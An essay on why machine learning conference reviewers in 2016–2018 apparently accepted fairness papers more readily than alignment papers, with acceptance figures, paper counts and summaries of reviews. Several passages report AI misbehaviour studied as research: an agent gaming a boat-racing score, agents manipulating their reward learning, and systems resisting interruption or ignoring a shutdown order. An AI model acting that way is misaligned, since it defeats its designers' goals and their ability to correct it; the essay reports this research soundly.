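# Why machine learning reviewers accepted fairness research more readily than alignment research, 2016–2018

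## What were fairness and alignment research in 2016–2018, and how did reviewers judge papers?

Algorithmic fairness and AI alignment are fields of research on how AI systems go wrong. Fairness research defines, measures and tries to reduce discrimination by learned models, especially between groups such as races or sexes. Alignment research tries to make AI systems, especially very capable future ones, pursue what people intend. On the usual account, fairness became a normal subject between 2016 and 2018 at the main machine learning conferences, while alignment stayed marginal. These conferences were the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, which became NeurIPS in late 2018) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

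Conference papers carry more weight in machine learning than in most sciences, where journals are more prestigious. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) warn that the number of papers a researcher has at top conferences can become a proxy for the researcher's quality, and that companies have begun to use such counts in performance reviews. Doctoral students therefore have good reason to avoid a subject if reviewers reject papers on it.

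### Fairness research

Courts use learned models to predict whether a released defendant will commit another crime. The training data records arrests rather than crimes, and police arrest some groups at higher rates than others. A model that fits the data well will reproduce this skew. Discrimination can also arise without any prejudice in the data. A model that minimises its average error will fit the majority best, because the majority supplies most of the examples.

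*A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, which grew out of a March 2018 meeting of about 50 experts in Philadelphia, sorts the field's definitions of fairness into two families. Statistical definitions fix a few protected groups and require some measure to be equal, or nearly equal, across them. Equalized odds, for example, requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A lender that meets this standard approves the same share of people who would repay in every group, and the same share of people who would default in every group. Individual definitions instead require that similar people receive similar treatment, which depends on an agreed measure of similarity. Most papers of the period used statistical definitions because anyone can check them without making assumptions about the data.

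In 2016, fairness research was still a small field with less than a decade of literature. Dino Pedreschi and other data-mining researchers began to publish on discrimination in the late 2000s, and *A Snapshot* describes only a "trickle" of papers each year after that. A workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning started in 2014, and its fifth workshop, FAT/ML (2018), was held in Stockholm in July 2018. By then the field also had its own conference, FAT\*, which first met at New York University's law school in February 2018. The conference, now called ACM FAccT, announced 17 refereed papers and expected more than 450 people. The proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), include a mathematical analysis of how much accuracy models lose when they are made fair, an audit of commercial software that guesses sex from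 faces, and an essay on political philosophy.

### Alignment research and its three strands

A system can do exactly what its objective specifies and still do something nobody wanted. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at the AI lab OpenAI, described an agent trained on a boat-racing video game. The agent went in circles, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. Alignment researchers worry about the same failure in far more capable systems.

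The division between alignment and fairness research is partly a matter of custom. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that if AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, then it includes research on bias. The paper also shows that safety researchers often treat bias as marginal because they define their field by catastrophic risks from future systems. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) also describes continuities between alignment and fairness research, and the organisers of SafeML (2019), a workshop on safety in machine learning, invited researchers from both value alignment and fairness.

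Within alignment, three kinds of work went on side by side in 2016–2018, and they differed a great deal in form.

University groups, notably at Berkeley, and labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind worked on reward learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In reward learning, the system has to infer what a person wants from the person's behaviour, from comparisons, or from a written reward that it treats as evidence rather than a definitive statement. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function that predicts these choices, the agent trains on it, and the person then compares new clips. The paper took a familiar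 machine learning form, with an algorithm, test tasks and a baseline to beat.

Agent foundations was the mathematical programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley and one of the first organisations to work on alignment. Its researchers studied idealised reasoners. They asked, for instance, what probability such a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement it has not had time to prove or refute, or how it could trust a successor that reasons better than it does. They answered with definitions and theorems, and published mostly outside machine learning venues.

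The remaining strand was informal conceptual writing, published on personal blogs, on the discussion site LessWrong and, from 2018, on the Alignment Forum. An author might argue that a capable system would resist being switched off, or sketch a training scheme that nobody could yet try. Readers replied in the comments, but no referees reviewed the posts before publication.

Agent foundations research and forum writing on alignment were mostly not submitted to NIPS, so their absence from the programme is weak evidence about reviewers' tastes. Reward learning was the strand of alignment research that competed on the same terms as fairness.

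### How NIPS and ICML judged a paper

Authors sent NIPS a paper with their names removed, with eight pages of content in 2018. The programme chairs, who ran the process, assigned it to an area chair, an established researcher in charge of some 20 or 30 submissions. Several anonymous reviewers wrote reports and gave scores, the authors replied, and the reviewers and area chair discussed the paper before a decision. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports that 3,242 reviewers wrote 13,674 reviews for the 2016 conference, more than five per paper. Of the 12,154 reviews that arrived before the authors replied, only 1,193 had a different score afterwards. ICML worked in broadly the same way, with anonymised submissions, reviewers and area chairs.

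Software did much of the matching of papers to reviewers. In 2016 it calculated two similarity scores, one comparing the paper's text with the reviewer's publications and one comparing the subject areas that authors and reviewers had selected. It then added the scores and multiplied the sum by a factor for the reviewer's stated interest. *The review process for NIPS 2016* (von Luxburg, Guyon and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the full list of 62 subject areas, which has no entry for fairness or safety. Authors in either field had to choose another area, such as reinforcement learning or "Other Machine Learning Topics". Shah and colleagues compared the subject areas of submitted and accepted papers and found no significant difference (p = 0.60), but that test could not detect a bias for or against an unlisted field.

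Reviewers in 2016 scored papers from 1 to 5 on four criteria: technical quality, novelty, potential impact or usefulness, and clarity. A 3 meant good enough for a poster, supposedly the top 30% of submissions, and a 4 meant the top 3%. But nearly 60% of the scores reviewers gave were 3 or higher, so the area chairs, who worked in pairs and had no fixed cut-off, had to reject many papers with good scores.

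By 2018 NIPS used a single overall score from 1 to 10 but still asked reviewers to comment on quality, clarity, originality and significance. On quality, NIPS asked reviewers in its *Reviewer, AC & SAC Guidelines* (2018) to consider whether theoretical analysis or experimental results supported the claims, and whether the work was complete or still in progress. It had put this more bluntly in its *Reviewer Instructions* (2013), which asked whether the paper was a complete piece of work or "merely a position paper". A prose argument with neither theorem nor experiment was therefore at a disadvantage, whatever its subject. But in both years NIPS also told reviewers to prefer solid technical papers in new territory to small advances on familiar problems, which should have helped newcomers from both fields.

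Anonymity was imperfect. Area chairs could see authors' names in 2016, though by 2018 only more senior organisers could. Many authors also put their papers online before a decision (43% in 2017, according to NIPS's *Opening Remarks* (2017)). NIPS accepted 29% of the posted papers and 15% of the others. Among posted papers, it accepted 35% of those that had been seen online and 25% of the rest. Famous names may have swayed some reviewers, but authors may also be more likely to post strong papers, and colleagues more likely to notice them. The organisers said that many hypotheses fitted the figures.

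The table gives the acceptance rates. The 2016 figures come from Shah and colleagues, the 2017 figures from NIPS, and the 2018 totals from the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *NeurIPS 2018 Conference Review*. The 2018 orals and the ICML numbers come from the website Paper Copilot (*NIPS 2018 Venue Overview*, *ICML 2017 Venue Overview* and *ICML 2018 Venue Overview*).

| Conference | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Orals |
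|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | 2,425 | 568 | 23.4% | 45 |
| NIPS 2017 | 3,240 | 679 | 21.0% | 40 |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 4,854 | 1,010 | 20.8% | 30 |
| ICML 2017 | 1,676 | 434 | 25.9% | – |
| ICML 2018 | 2,473 | 621 | 25.1% | – |

These refereed papers make up the conference's main track. Most NIPS authors presented their papers as posters, and a small share gave orals, which are talks to a large audience. In 2016 the programme chairs made the final choice of orals, considering variety and thought-provoking ideas as well as the reviewers' assessments of merit. Paper Copilot lists all 621 ICML papers from 2018 as orals, so oral status sets papers apart only at NIPS.

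Workshops are one- or two-day meetings on a single theme, each with its own organisers and standards. NeurIPS 2018 had about 40. Black in AI (2018), for example, welcomed position papers, unfinished work and work that was already published. A field can therefore fill a workshop every year without persuading any main-track reviewers.

In 2013, NIPS began publishing the anonymous reviews of accepted papers, but it kept reviews of rejected papers private. Outsiders can therefore read what reviewers disliked about an accepted alignment paper, but they can read the reviews of a rejected one only if its authors release them.

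### How much a single decision depended on chance

In 2014 the programme chairs of NIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested how much a paper's outcome depended on who reviewed it. They had two committees independently judge 170 of the 1,678 submissions. They divided the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the same expertise. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%. *The NIPS Experiment* (2014), a blog post, made that figure widely known.

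The two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. If each had accepted a quarter of them at random, they would have disagreed on only 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). One committee accepted 43 papers, and the other would have accepted just 22 of those, so about half the programme would have changed with a different set of reviewers. The sample is small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of the accepted papers would have been accepted again.

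They traced the disagreement to the reviewers' scores. Their statistical model splits each score into three parts: a component shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and a remainder specific to that reviewer's view of that paper. The shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the reviewer-specific part 1.27, so after correcting for harshness, about half of the variation in scores is one person's opinion. Reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. Scores had no significant correlation with later citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak correlation among rejected papers (0.22).

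The conference grew more than fivefold in the following years, and its decisions stayed about as noisy. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, and one rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less on which papers should get talks. One committee chose 29 papers for an oral or a spotlight (a shorter talk), the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

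One rejected alignment paper, or one fairness paper accepted for an oral presentation, is very weak evidence of what reviewers thought of a field. Even a few rejections in a row mean little. At the 2017 acceptance rate, five average papers would all be rejected about 31% of the time. Twenty would all be rejected less than 1% of the time, so a pattern on that scale would need an explanation.

These experiments measure only chance, not bias. Both committees came from the same pool of researchers, so if the whole pool disliked papers about future AI, both committees would have rejected them and the experiment would have recorded agreement. Cortes and Lawrence defend some inconsistency on related grounds, arguing that it can keep reviewers from shutting out one type of paper every time.

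### The proposed explanations

Those who think reviewers did treat the two fields differently have offered six reasons:

- Fairness problems came with exact definitions and public datasets, so researchers could write them up as ordinary machine learning papers.
- Biased systems were already harming people, and discrimination law supplied both a vocabulary and a reason to act.
- Alignment researchers justified their work by harms from AI systems that did not yet exist, and reviewers took this for speculation.
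- Much alignment writing was conceptual argument, a style that machine learning reviewers had little practice in judging.
- Alignment had close ties to a community outside academia, which made reviewers wary of it.
- Companies, foundations and well-known institutions sponsored fairness research and lent it respectability.

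## Were fairness papers really accepted more readily?

The conference programmes show that in 2017 and 2018 NIPS and ICML published roughly five fairness papers for every alignment paper, and that fairness papers received more of the honours. The usual account also claims that reviewers were more likely to accept a fairness paper than an alignment paper. Checking that claim requires knowing how many papers of each kind they rejected, and neither conference has published those figures.

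### Counting the papers

Two published counts of fairness papers cover these years, and they use different criteria. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* counts NeurIPS main-track papers that mention fairness or bias in the title, with 10 in 2017 and 16 in 2018. This count may include papers unrelated to discrimination, because "bias" is also a common statistical term for an estimate that is wrong on average.

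For *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe searched the titles of 9,392 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and two other conferences between 2017 and 2020 for words such as "fair", "justice", "bias" and "discriminate". They read the abstracts of the 187 matches and kept 166 papers. The full list, printed in the paper, includes 7 papers from NIPS 2017, 7 from NeurIPS 2018, 2 from ICML 2017 and 11 from ICML 2018.

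The printed list omits at least four NIPS papers with some form of "discrimination" in their titles: *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* and *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* from 2017, and *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* and *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* from 2018. Adding them would bring the NIPS count to 9 in each year. Any title search also misses papers like *Multicalibration* (ICML 2018), which has no fairness word in its title, though *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* discusses it as an advance in defining fairness. The list also includes a couple of borderline ICML papers on summarising large datasets, in which fairness is one requirement alongside privacy or diversity.

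Neither count gives a main-track figure for 2016. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, used a wider set of search terms, including title fragments such as "equal", "equit", "disparate" and "parit", and then checked the results by hand. Those terms match at least three fairness papers in the NIPS 2016 main track: *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which introduced equalized odds; *Fairness in Learning*, on sequential decisions; and a paper on removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent words.

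There is no comparable published count of alignment papers, and searching titles would be little help in making one because the field had no settled vocabulary. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, was the clearest alignment paper at NIPS 2016, and its abstract proposes a formal definition of the value alignment problem. But its title mentions neither safety nor values, and the conference website lists its keywords as preference learning, game theory and active learning.

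A workable rule is to count a main-track paper if its title or abstract presents the work as a way of making a system's objective match what a person wants, or as a limit on how far anyone can do that. At least six papers qualify:

- *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (NIPS 2016) describes a game in which a robot and a person share the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is.
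- *Inverse Reward Design* (NIPS 2017) treats the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wanted.
- *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (NIPS 2017) is the paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from comparisons of short clips.
- *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (NeurIPS 2018) combines those comparisons with examples of people playing.
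- *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (NeurIPS 2018) is a negative result about working out what people want from what they do.
- *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2018) makes the 2016 game faster to solve.

The table's first fairness column counts papers by title words alone, using the AI Index's figures for 2017 and 2018 and the three papers above for 2016. The second uses the printed list from Dolata and colleagues, without the four missing papers.

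| Conference | Accepted papers | Fairness (title words) | Fairness (title and abstract) | Alignment (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2016 | 568 | 3 | – | 1 |
| NIPS 2017 | 679 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 1,010 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| ICML 2017 | 434 | – | 2 | 0 |
| ICML 2018 | 621 | – | 11 | 1 |

Two more NIPS papers could arguably be counted as alignment research. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) keeps a learning agent out of situations it cannot reverse, which many safety researchers care about, but it takes the agent's task as given. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) concerns an agent that acts on a person's behalf and tries not to surprise them. Counting both would add one alignment paper to 2016 and one to 2017. The rule also excludes the many papers that infer a reward from demonstrations solely to teach a robot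 a skill. A critic could add several papers to the alignment total, but only a very generous definition would close the gap with fairness.

Fairness was still a small subject. By the AI Index's count, it made up 1.5% of the NIPS main track in 2017 and 1.6% in 2018, so it grew only slightly faster than the conference did. The list printed by Dolata and colleagues shows no growth at NIPS between those years, but a rise at ICML from 0.5% of papers to 1.8%. Fairness grew much faster in the NIPS workshops. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counts 24 papers at fairness-related workshops in 2017 and 109 in 2018. People who remember fairness suddenly being everywhere at NIPS may be remembering the workshops as much as the main track.

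### A study that found no clear trend

One study seems to contradict these figures. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers from AI, robotics and computing conferences and journals for 28 terms related to ethics. They found growing interest at AAAI and IJCAI, two conferences that cover AI more broadly, but called the data for NIPS and ICML "not conclusive". NIPS had three matches in 2016 and three in 2017. ICML had none in 2016 and three in 2017.

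The search terms explain this. They include "privacy", "security", "moral" and "unemployment", but not "fairness" or "discrimination", and "bias" counts only in the phrase "machine bias". Dolata and colleagues list nine NIPS and ICML papers from 2017, and none of them has any of the 28 terms in its title. The alignment papers' titles do not contain any of the terms either, since "safety", "alignment" and "reward" are not among them. The study is therefore no evidence that fairness research failed to grow at the two conferences, and it cannot be used to compare fairness with alignment.

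Among papers whose abstracts Prates and colleagues could search, an ethics term in the abstract also appeared in the title only 11.5% of the time. Many of those papers presumably mentioned ethics in passing, and a paper mainly about fairness is much more likely to have the word in its title. Still, title counts are best treated as minimums.

### Where the other alignment papers appeared

Much alignment research appeared outside the main tracks of NIPS and ICML. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) listed six papers from that year's conference that were relevant to long-term safety. Two were in the main track, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and the borderline paper on safe exploration. The other four were at workshops, three of them at one on reliable machine learning. These four included a paper on agents that might manipulate the process by which they learn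 their reward, and a poster on the drawbacks of making robots too compliant. Krakovna, a safety researcher, was pleased to see so much safety work at NIPS but wished less of it had been about inferring rewards.

She also pointed to two papers at that summer's Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). *Safely Interruptible Agents* is about how to train an agent that does not learn to resist interruption, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives a theory of agents that learn to predict one another. In 2017 IJCAI published at least three alignment papers: *The Off-Switch Game*, *Should Robots Be Obedient?* and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. The following year a new conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES) published *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018), a reply to some of this work. It showed that a system designed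 to learn a person's values may ignore an order to shut down if its programmers have made a mistake in its model of those values.

Some of the best-known alignment papers of the period appeared only online. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was a research agenda, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) was a set of small test environments, and *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) was a proposal for training systems by having them argue against each other in front of a human judge.

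There is little basis for reading this as a list of rejections. UAI and IJCAI are competitive refereed conferences, and a researcher might prefer either of them for a theoretical paper. Authors rarely reveal where they first sent their work. Fairness researchers also published elsewhere, at FAT\* and at data-mining conferences. All six alignment papers that did get into NIPS and ICML are about reward learning, and three come from one Berkeley group that included Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan. These papers show that reviewers at the two conferences could accept alignment work, but the evidence comes from one strand of the field and a small group of authors.

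### Awards, orals and invited talks

Fairness did best at ICML in 2018. ICML (2018) gave one of its two best paper awards to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, which shows that common fairness criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect. One of the three runners-up was *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, on protecting minority groups when the system does not know who belongs to them. So two of the five honoured papers were about fairness, although Dolata and colleagues counted only 11 fairness papers among the 621 in the programme. If ICML had chosen the five at random, the chance of at least two being fairness papers would have been about 0.3%.

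That figure overstates the case somewhat. People noticed the coincidence only afterwards, and some other small subject could have had a lucky year instead. A best paper award also depends on the taste of a few senior people. But it is hard to believe that ICML's organisers considered fairness a lesser kind of machine learning.

The signs were similar at NIPS. In 2017, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt gave a tutorial on fairness, and Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, gave an invited talk called *The Trouble with Bias*. The invited talks listed by NIPS (2018) included one on accountability and algorithmic bias and another on machine learning and public policy, but none with a title about alignment.

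Alignment research received its main honour in 2017, when NIPS chose *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, for an oral presentation. This put the paper, which is about misspecified rewards, in the top 1.2% of submissions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had been a poster the year before.

Some of these honours are better evidence than others of how reviewers judged papers. Organisers choose tutorials and invited speakers, and no referee scores a submission against its rivals. Crawford's talk shows that the organisers wanted several thousand people to hear about bias, but not how an anonymous reviewer would have scored a fairness paper. An oral is better evidence, because the paper must first get through review. Alignment has one real success on that measure, though chance plays a large part in which papers get talks. That success does rule out the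 simplest version of the story, in which the machine learning establishment refused to consider alignment at all.

### The missing submission figures

All of these counts are of papers that got in. Suppose that in 2017 researchers sent NIPS 50 fairness papers and 10 alignment papers, and that reviewers accepted 20% of each, close to the overall rate of 21%. NIPS would then have published 10 fairness papers and 2 alignment papers, which is what the AI Index's count and the alignment count above show. Nobody would have favoured either field. Other numbers of submissions would produce the same programme from very different behaviour by reviewers:

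| Fairness papers submitted | Alignment papers submitted | Fairness acceptance rate | Alignment acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 25 | 20 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 5 | 10% | 40% |

In the last row, reviewers accept alignment papers at four times the rate of fairness papers, but fairness still has five times as many accepted papers. The submission numbers are invented, but we can't tell from the programme which row is closest to the truth.

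*A Snapshot* describes fairness growing from a niche topic into a major subfield within about two years, so researchers must have been submitting more fairness papers to conferences. The workshop figures also hint at this. Fairness papers at NIPS workshops more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2018, while those in the main track rose by 60% at most. If main-track submissions had grown as fast as workshop papers, the main track's acceptance rate for fairness would have fallen. This is a loose argument, because the workshop total depends heavily on how many fairness workshops NIPS hosted that year. But it shows how a field can become far more visible without reviewers becoming more willing to accept its papers.

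The ratio of workshop papers to main-track papers gives no sign that alignment had unusual trouble moving from workshops to the main track. NIPS 2017 had 2.4 workshop papers on fairness for every one in the main track. Krakovna's list for 2016 has two workshop papers for every main-track paper. The similarity may be an accident, because her list is a personal selection of six papers, uses a broader definition of safety, and covers a different year. Still, a strong bias against alignment papers in the main track might have produced a list with a larger share of workshop papers.

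Even the true number of alignment submissions might not settle the question, because the field was so small. If prejudiced reviewers had accepted alignment papers at half the usual rate, they would still have accepted two or more out of ten submissions about 28% of the time. Without prejudice, they would have accepted one or none about 35% of the time, so a count of two would be unsurprising in either case.

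The quality of the submissions is also unknown. A higher acceptance rate for fairness papers would be evidence of favour only if they were no better than the alignment papers by the reviewers' ordinary standards. By 2017, fairness had attracted established theorists and statisticians, who knew how to write for NIPS. Some alignment authors did too, but others were new to machine learning conferences.

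The programme chairs have the titles and abstracts of the rejected papers, so they could apply the same counting rule to them and calculate an acceptance rate for each field. Those rates would not account for papers that were never submitted. If alignment researchers expected unfavourable reviews, they may have submitted only their safest work and put the rest online or taken it to a workshop. Their acceptance rate could then have looked normal even though reviewers' tastes, or researchers' beliefs about those tastes, kept most of the field's work from being submitted.

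## What did reviewers write about the two kinds of paper?

The reviews that NIPS published with its accepted papers are the most direct evidence of what reviewers thought. Reviewers of fairness and alignment papers made many of the same technical complaints, about unclear notation, small experiments and results too close to earlier work. They differed more in how they judged the problem a paper addressed. Reviewers of fairness papers often called it important, and a few recommended a flawed paper partly for that reason. Reviewers of alignment papers did so less often. None of them objected to long-term risk, superintelligence or an author's associations, though two disliked wording that they connected with "strong AI" or "AI safety".

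### Two papers from 2016

Six people reviewed *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which introduced equalized odds, and four called fairness an important or pressing problem. One, who claimed expert knowledge of the area, described it as "incredibly important and foundational" and expected the paper to be highly influential. This reviewer particularly liked the incentives the definition creates, since a company that has to meet it benefits from collecting more data on protected groups. Another recommended the paper for an oral presentation and called it "one for the books", despite struggling to follow the proofs.

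Other reviewers had doubts. A second expert pointed out that the idea of treating groups' errors equally was already implicit in work by Barocas and Selbst and in an article by the news organisation ProPublica on a system used in criminal sentencing. This reviewer also complained that the paper ignored many existing methods and tested its own only on a simple cut-off score, and ended up "a little torn". Another asked whether it was fair to make predictions for every group as inaccurate as those for the group that is hardest to predict. Yet another noticed that equality of opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds, protects only people who would repay a loan, so a lender could still favour one group among those who would default.

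The most serious objection came from a reviewer who rated their confidence as low. Equalized odds compares a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, so it relies on those records being unbiased. If an employer discriminated in the past, a model trained on its decisions could satisfy the criterion and still discriminate. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer still called this "a major flaw", but expected the paper to inspire discussion and further research, and concluded that it was a good contribution to a conference.

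The four reviewers of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, were less enthusiastic. One called the problem interesting, but none called it important. One thought the game between person and robot was new and potentially useful, but wanted an experiment with real data before believing it worked in practice. Another liked how the framework unified earlier models, but thought some of the proofs were "a bit hand wavy" and the theorems straightforward. A third also found the theory shallow, and concluded that the paper's value depended on how realistic and important the game was. The last reviewer doubted the paper's technical quality and novelty, and thought one proof was either wrong or unclear and another was mathematically unsound.

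The reviews of the two papers differed most clearly on motivation. The low-confidence fairness reviewer told the authors to rewrite their abstract because the typical NIPS reader would not know the concept of fairness in learning. But this reviewer already thought the concept mattered, and explained why with their own example, a hiring model that copies human prejudice. The alignment reviewer who found the theory shallow asked the authors to explain why their game was important and which real situations it described. The paper did not give an example until page 6.

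This fits the idea that fairness was easier to appreciate because its harms were familiar and present-day, but the two papers also differed in ways that had little to do with their subjects. The fairness paper tested its method on real credit scores, broken down by race. The alignment paper used a robot navigating a small artificial grid, and one reviewer could not work out what the robot and the person were supposed to be doing. The fairness paper may simply have been better written for people outside the field, though several of its reviewers also found it hard to follow. It also had two reviewers who called themselves experts, while the alignment paper had none.

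The reviewer who wanted more motivation in an alignment paper also asked for more about King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Alignment researchers often use the story to illustrate a badly specified goal. Since the reviewer wanted more of it, they probably didn't dislike this way of talking about AI.

### The reward papers of 2017

A year later, all three reviewers of *Inverse Reward Design*, also by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, praised the problem it addressed. One called the problem important, another called it "a highly relevant topic for the NIPS audience", and the third said it had real-world relevance. The first also said the paper offered useful new perspectives on "the value alignment problem", using the phrase without comment, as a familiar term.

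The reviewers' complaints were about execution. The paper uses Bayes' rule to infer the intended reward from the written one. One reviewer could not tell whether a key calculation summed over the written rewards or the intended ones, and feared confusion "at the core idea of the whole paper". The authors' reply cleared this up, and the reviewer changed the score. Another reviewer wanted a proper definition of reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not intend, and suggested a better illustration, a racing game in which the agent earns points by cutting corners or driving over people. One reviewer accepted the toy experiments as a proof of concept but asked for a test with rewards from a real person.

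NIPS chose this paper for an oral, so alignment work could earn high honours even with toy experiments. The paper's reception also suggests that reviewers in 2016 asked for motivation more because of that year's paper than because they had a settled view of the field. However, different people wrote the two sets of reviews, and the authors had a year to learn how to present their work.

The reviewers of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) were less impressed. One recommended acceptance because the problem was important and the experiments were promising, and did not mind that the paper contained little theory and no guarantees. Another, in a three-sentence review, dismissed the method as a trivial extension of existing ones. The third found the paper clear and technically sound but hesitated to accept it because other researchers had already trained agents on people's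 preferences. The paper's main addition was to use deep neural networks and apply the approach to harder tasks.

In some tests, a program replaced the human judge and chose between clips according to the true score. Two of the reviewers were also puzzled that agents trained on these choices sometimes did better than agents given the true score itself, although the choices contain less information. One reviewer suggested that preferences might reflect how promising a situation is as well as its immediate reward, which could make learning easier. The other did not accept the paper's explanation that the learned reward was smoother, and wanted a more rigorous analysis.

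None of the three reviewers mentioned safety. They compared the paper with earlier reinforcement learning papers, and the two who criticized it said that too little of it was new. That complaint can be made about a paper on any subject, and at least one fairness paper that year received it.

### Three fairness papers from 2017

*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) asks whether a risk score can have equal error rates across groups and also be calibrated, meaning that a score of 70% corresponds to a 70% chance in every group. Earlier researchers had shown that the two aims conflict except in trivial cases. One reviewer found the new results "not entirely surprising" given their work, and still did after the authors replied, but conceded that the paper usefully measured how much performance suffers. The other two reviewers praised the writing and called the topic important. One of them also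 valued the paper's relevance to machine learning in practice.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) received an even clearer allowance for its subject. The paper defines a prediction as fair if it would have been the same had the person been born a different race, for example. One reviewer found this definition the most valuable and convincing contribution, the algorithm less so, and the experiments least. Because the method relies on strong causal assumptions, this reviewer wanted to see how it performed when they were false. They also raised the problem of continuing discrimination. If customers avoid businesses owned by women, those businesses will default on loans more often, even if the bank's original decisions were unbiased.

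Another reviewer of *Counterfactual Fairness* called it a "concept" paper and gave it a weak accept. The reviewer considered the paper important but thought a concept paper ought to be much clearer. So at least one reviewer did not treat conceptual work as out of place at NIPS. But *Counterfactual Fairness* also had a formal definition, an algorithm and an application to law school data, so the review is weak evidence of how NIPS would have treated a purely verbal argument about fairness or alignment.

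*From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017) borrows an idea from economics, that a division is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's share, and applies it to how a model treats different groups. No group should prefer the treatment that another group receives. One reviewer said that it was paramount for models to be fair, but found that the paper lacked depth and was oversold, because the abstract described a general solution and the paper gave one only for linear models. Another wrote that, in terms of "core CS", the contribution was "not huge", but immediately added that this was not a problem, because the paper was well motivated and fairness was still a poorly understood area of machine learning.

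That last remark suggests that reviewers may also forgive a modest technical contribution because the field is young and a simple idea can still be useful. They sometimes treated alignment papers this way too. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies how several learning agents, such as self-driving cars, can tolerate human interruptions without learning the wrong lessons from them. One reviewer doubted that cars of different brands would share the information the method needs, but said this was hardly a criticism, "as one needs to start somewhere". Another called the problem important, praised the car example and wanted to see the paper published at NIPS. The third wanted experiments and noted that the analysis covered only simple systems that store a separate value for every situation.

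### Alignment papers at NeurIPS 2018

The two clearest alignment papers of 2018 drew very different reviews. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a theoretical paper, starts from the fact that the same behaviour can come from someone who pursues a goal competently or from someone who pursues the opposite goal and plans perversely. It argues that preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve this ambiguity.

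One reviewer found the paper "very high level", with strong claims and few facts to support them. The reviewer also noted that no experiment involved people and that the paper offered few solutions. The reviewer added that specialists already knew many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and that existing methods still performed well enough. Another reviewer was almost entirely positive and welcomed the connection to David Hume's argument that facts alone cannot tell us what ought to be.

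The third reviewer called the main result "a novel and important insight in value alignment" but noted that one of the theorems had already appeared in a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. The reviewer also thought an assumption in the main proof seemed contrived to make the numbers work out, but the authors' defence of it persuaded the reviewer to raise the score. NIPS had thus found at least one reviewer who knew the alignment literature well, and this reviewer, who was sympathetic to the subject, examined the paper's technical content most closely.

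The reviewers of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) mostly discussed its experiments. All three noted that it combined existing kinds of methods or feedback, but none treated this as a weakness, though two reviewers of the preferences paper had done so a year earlier. Two worried that most experiments replaced the human judge with a program that knew the true score. One of them eventually raised their rating, giving extra weight to the paper's scholarship and writing, while the other stayed at weak accept.

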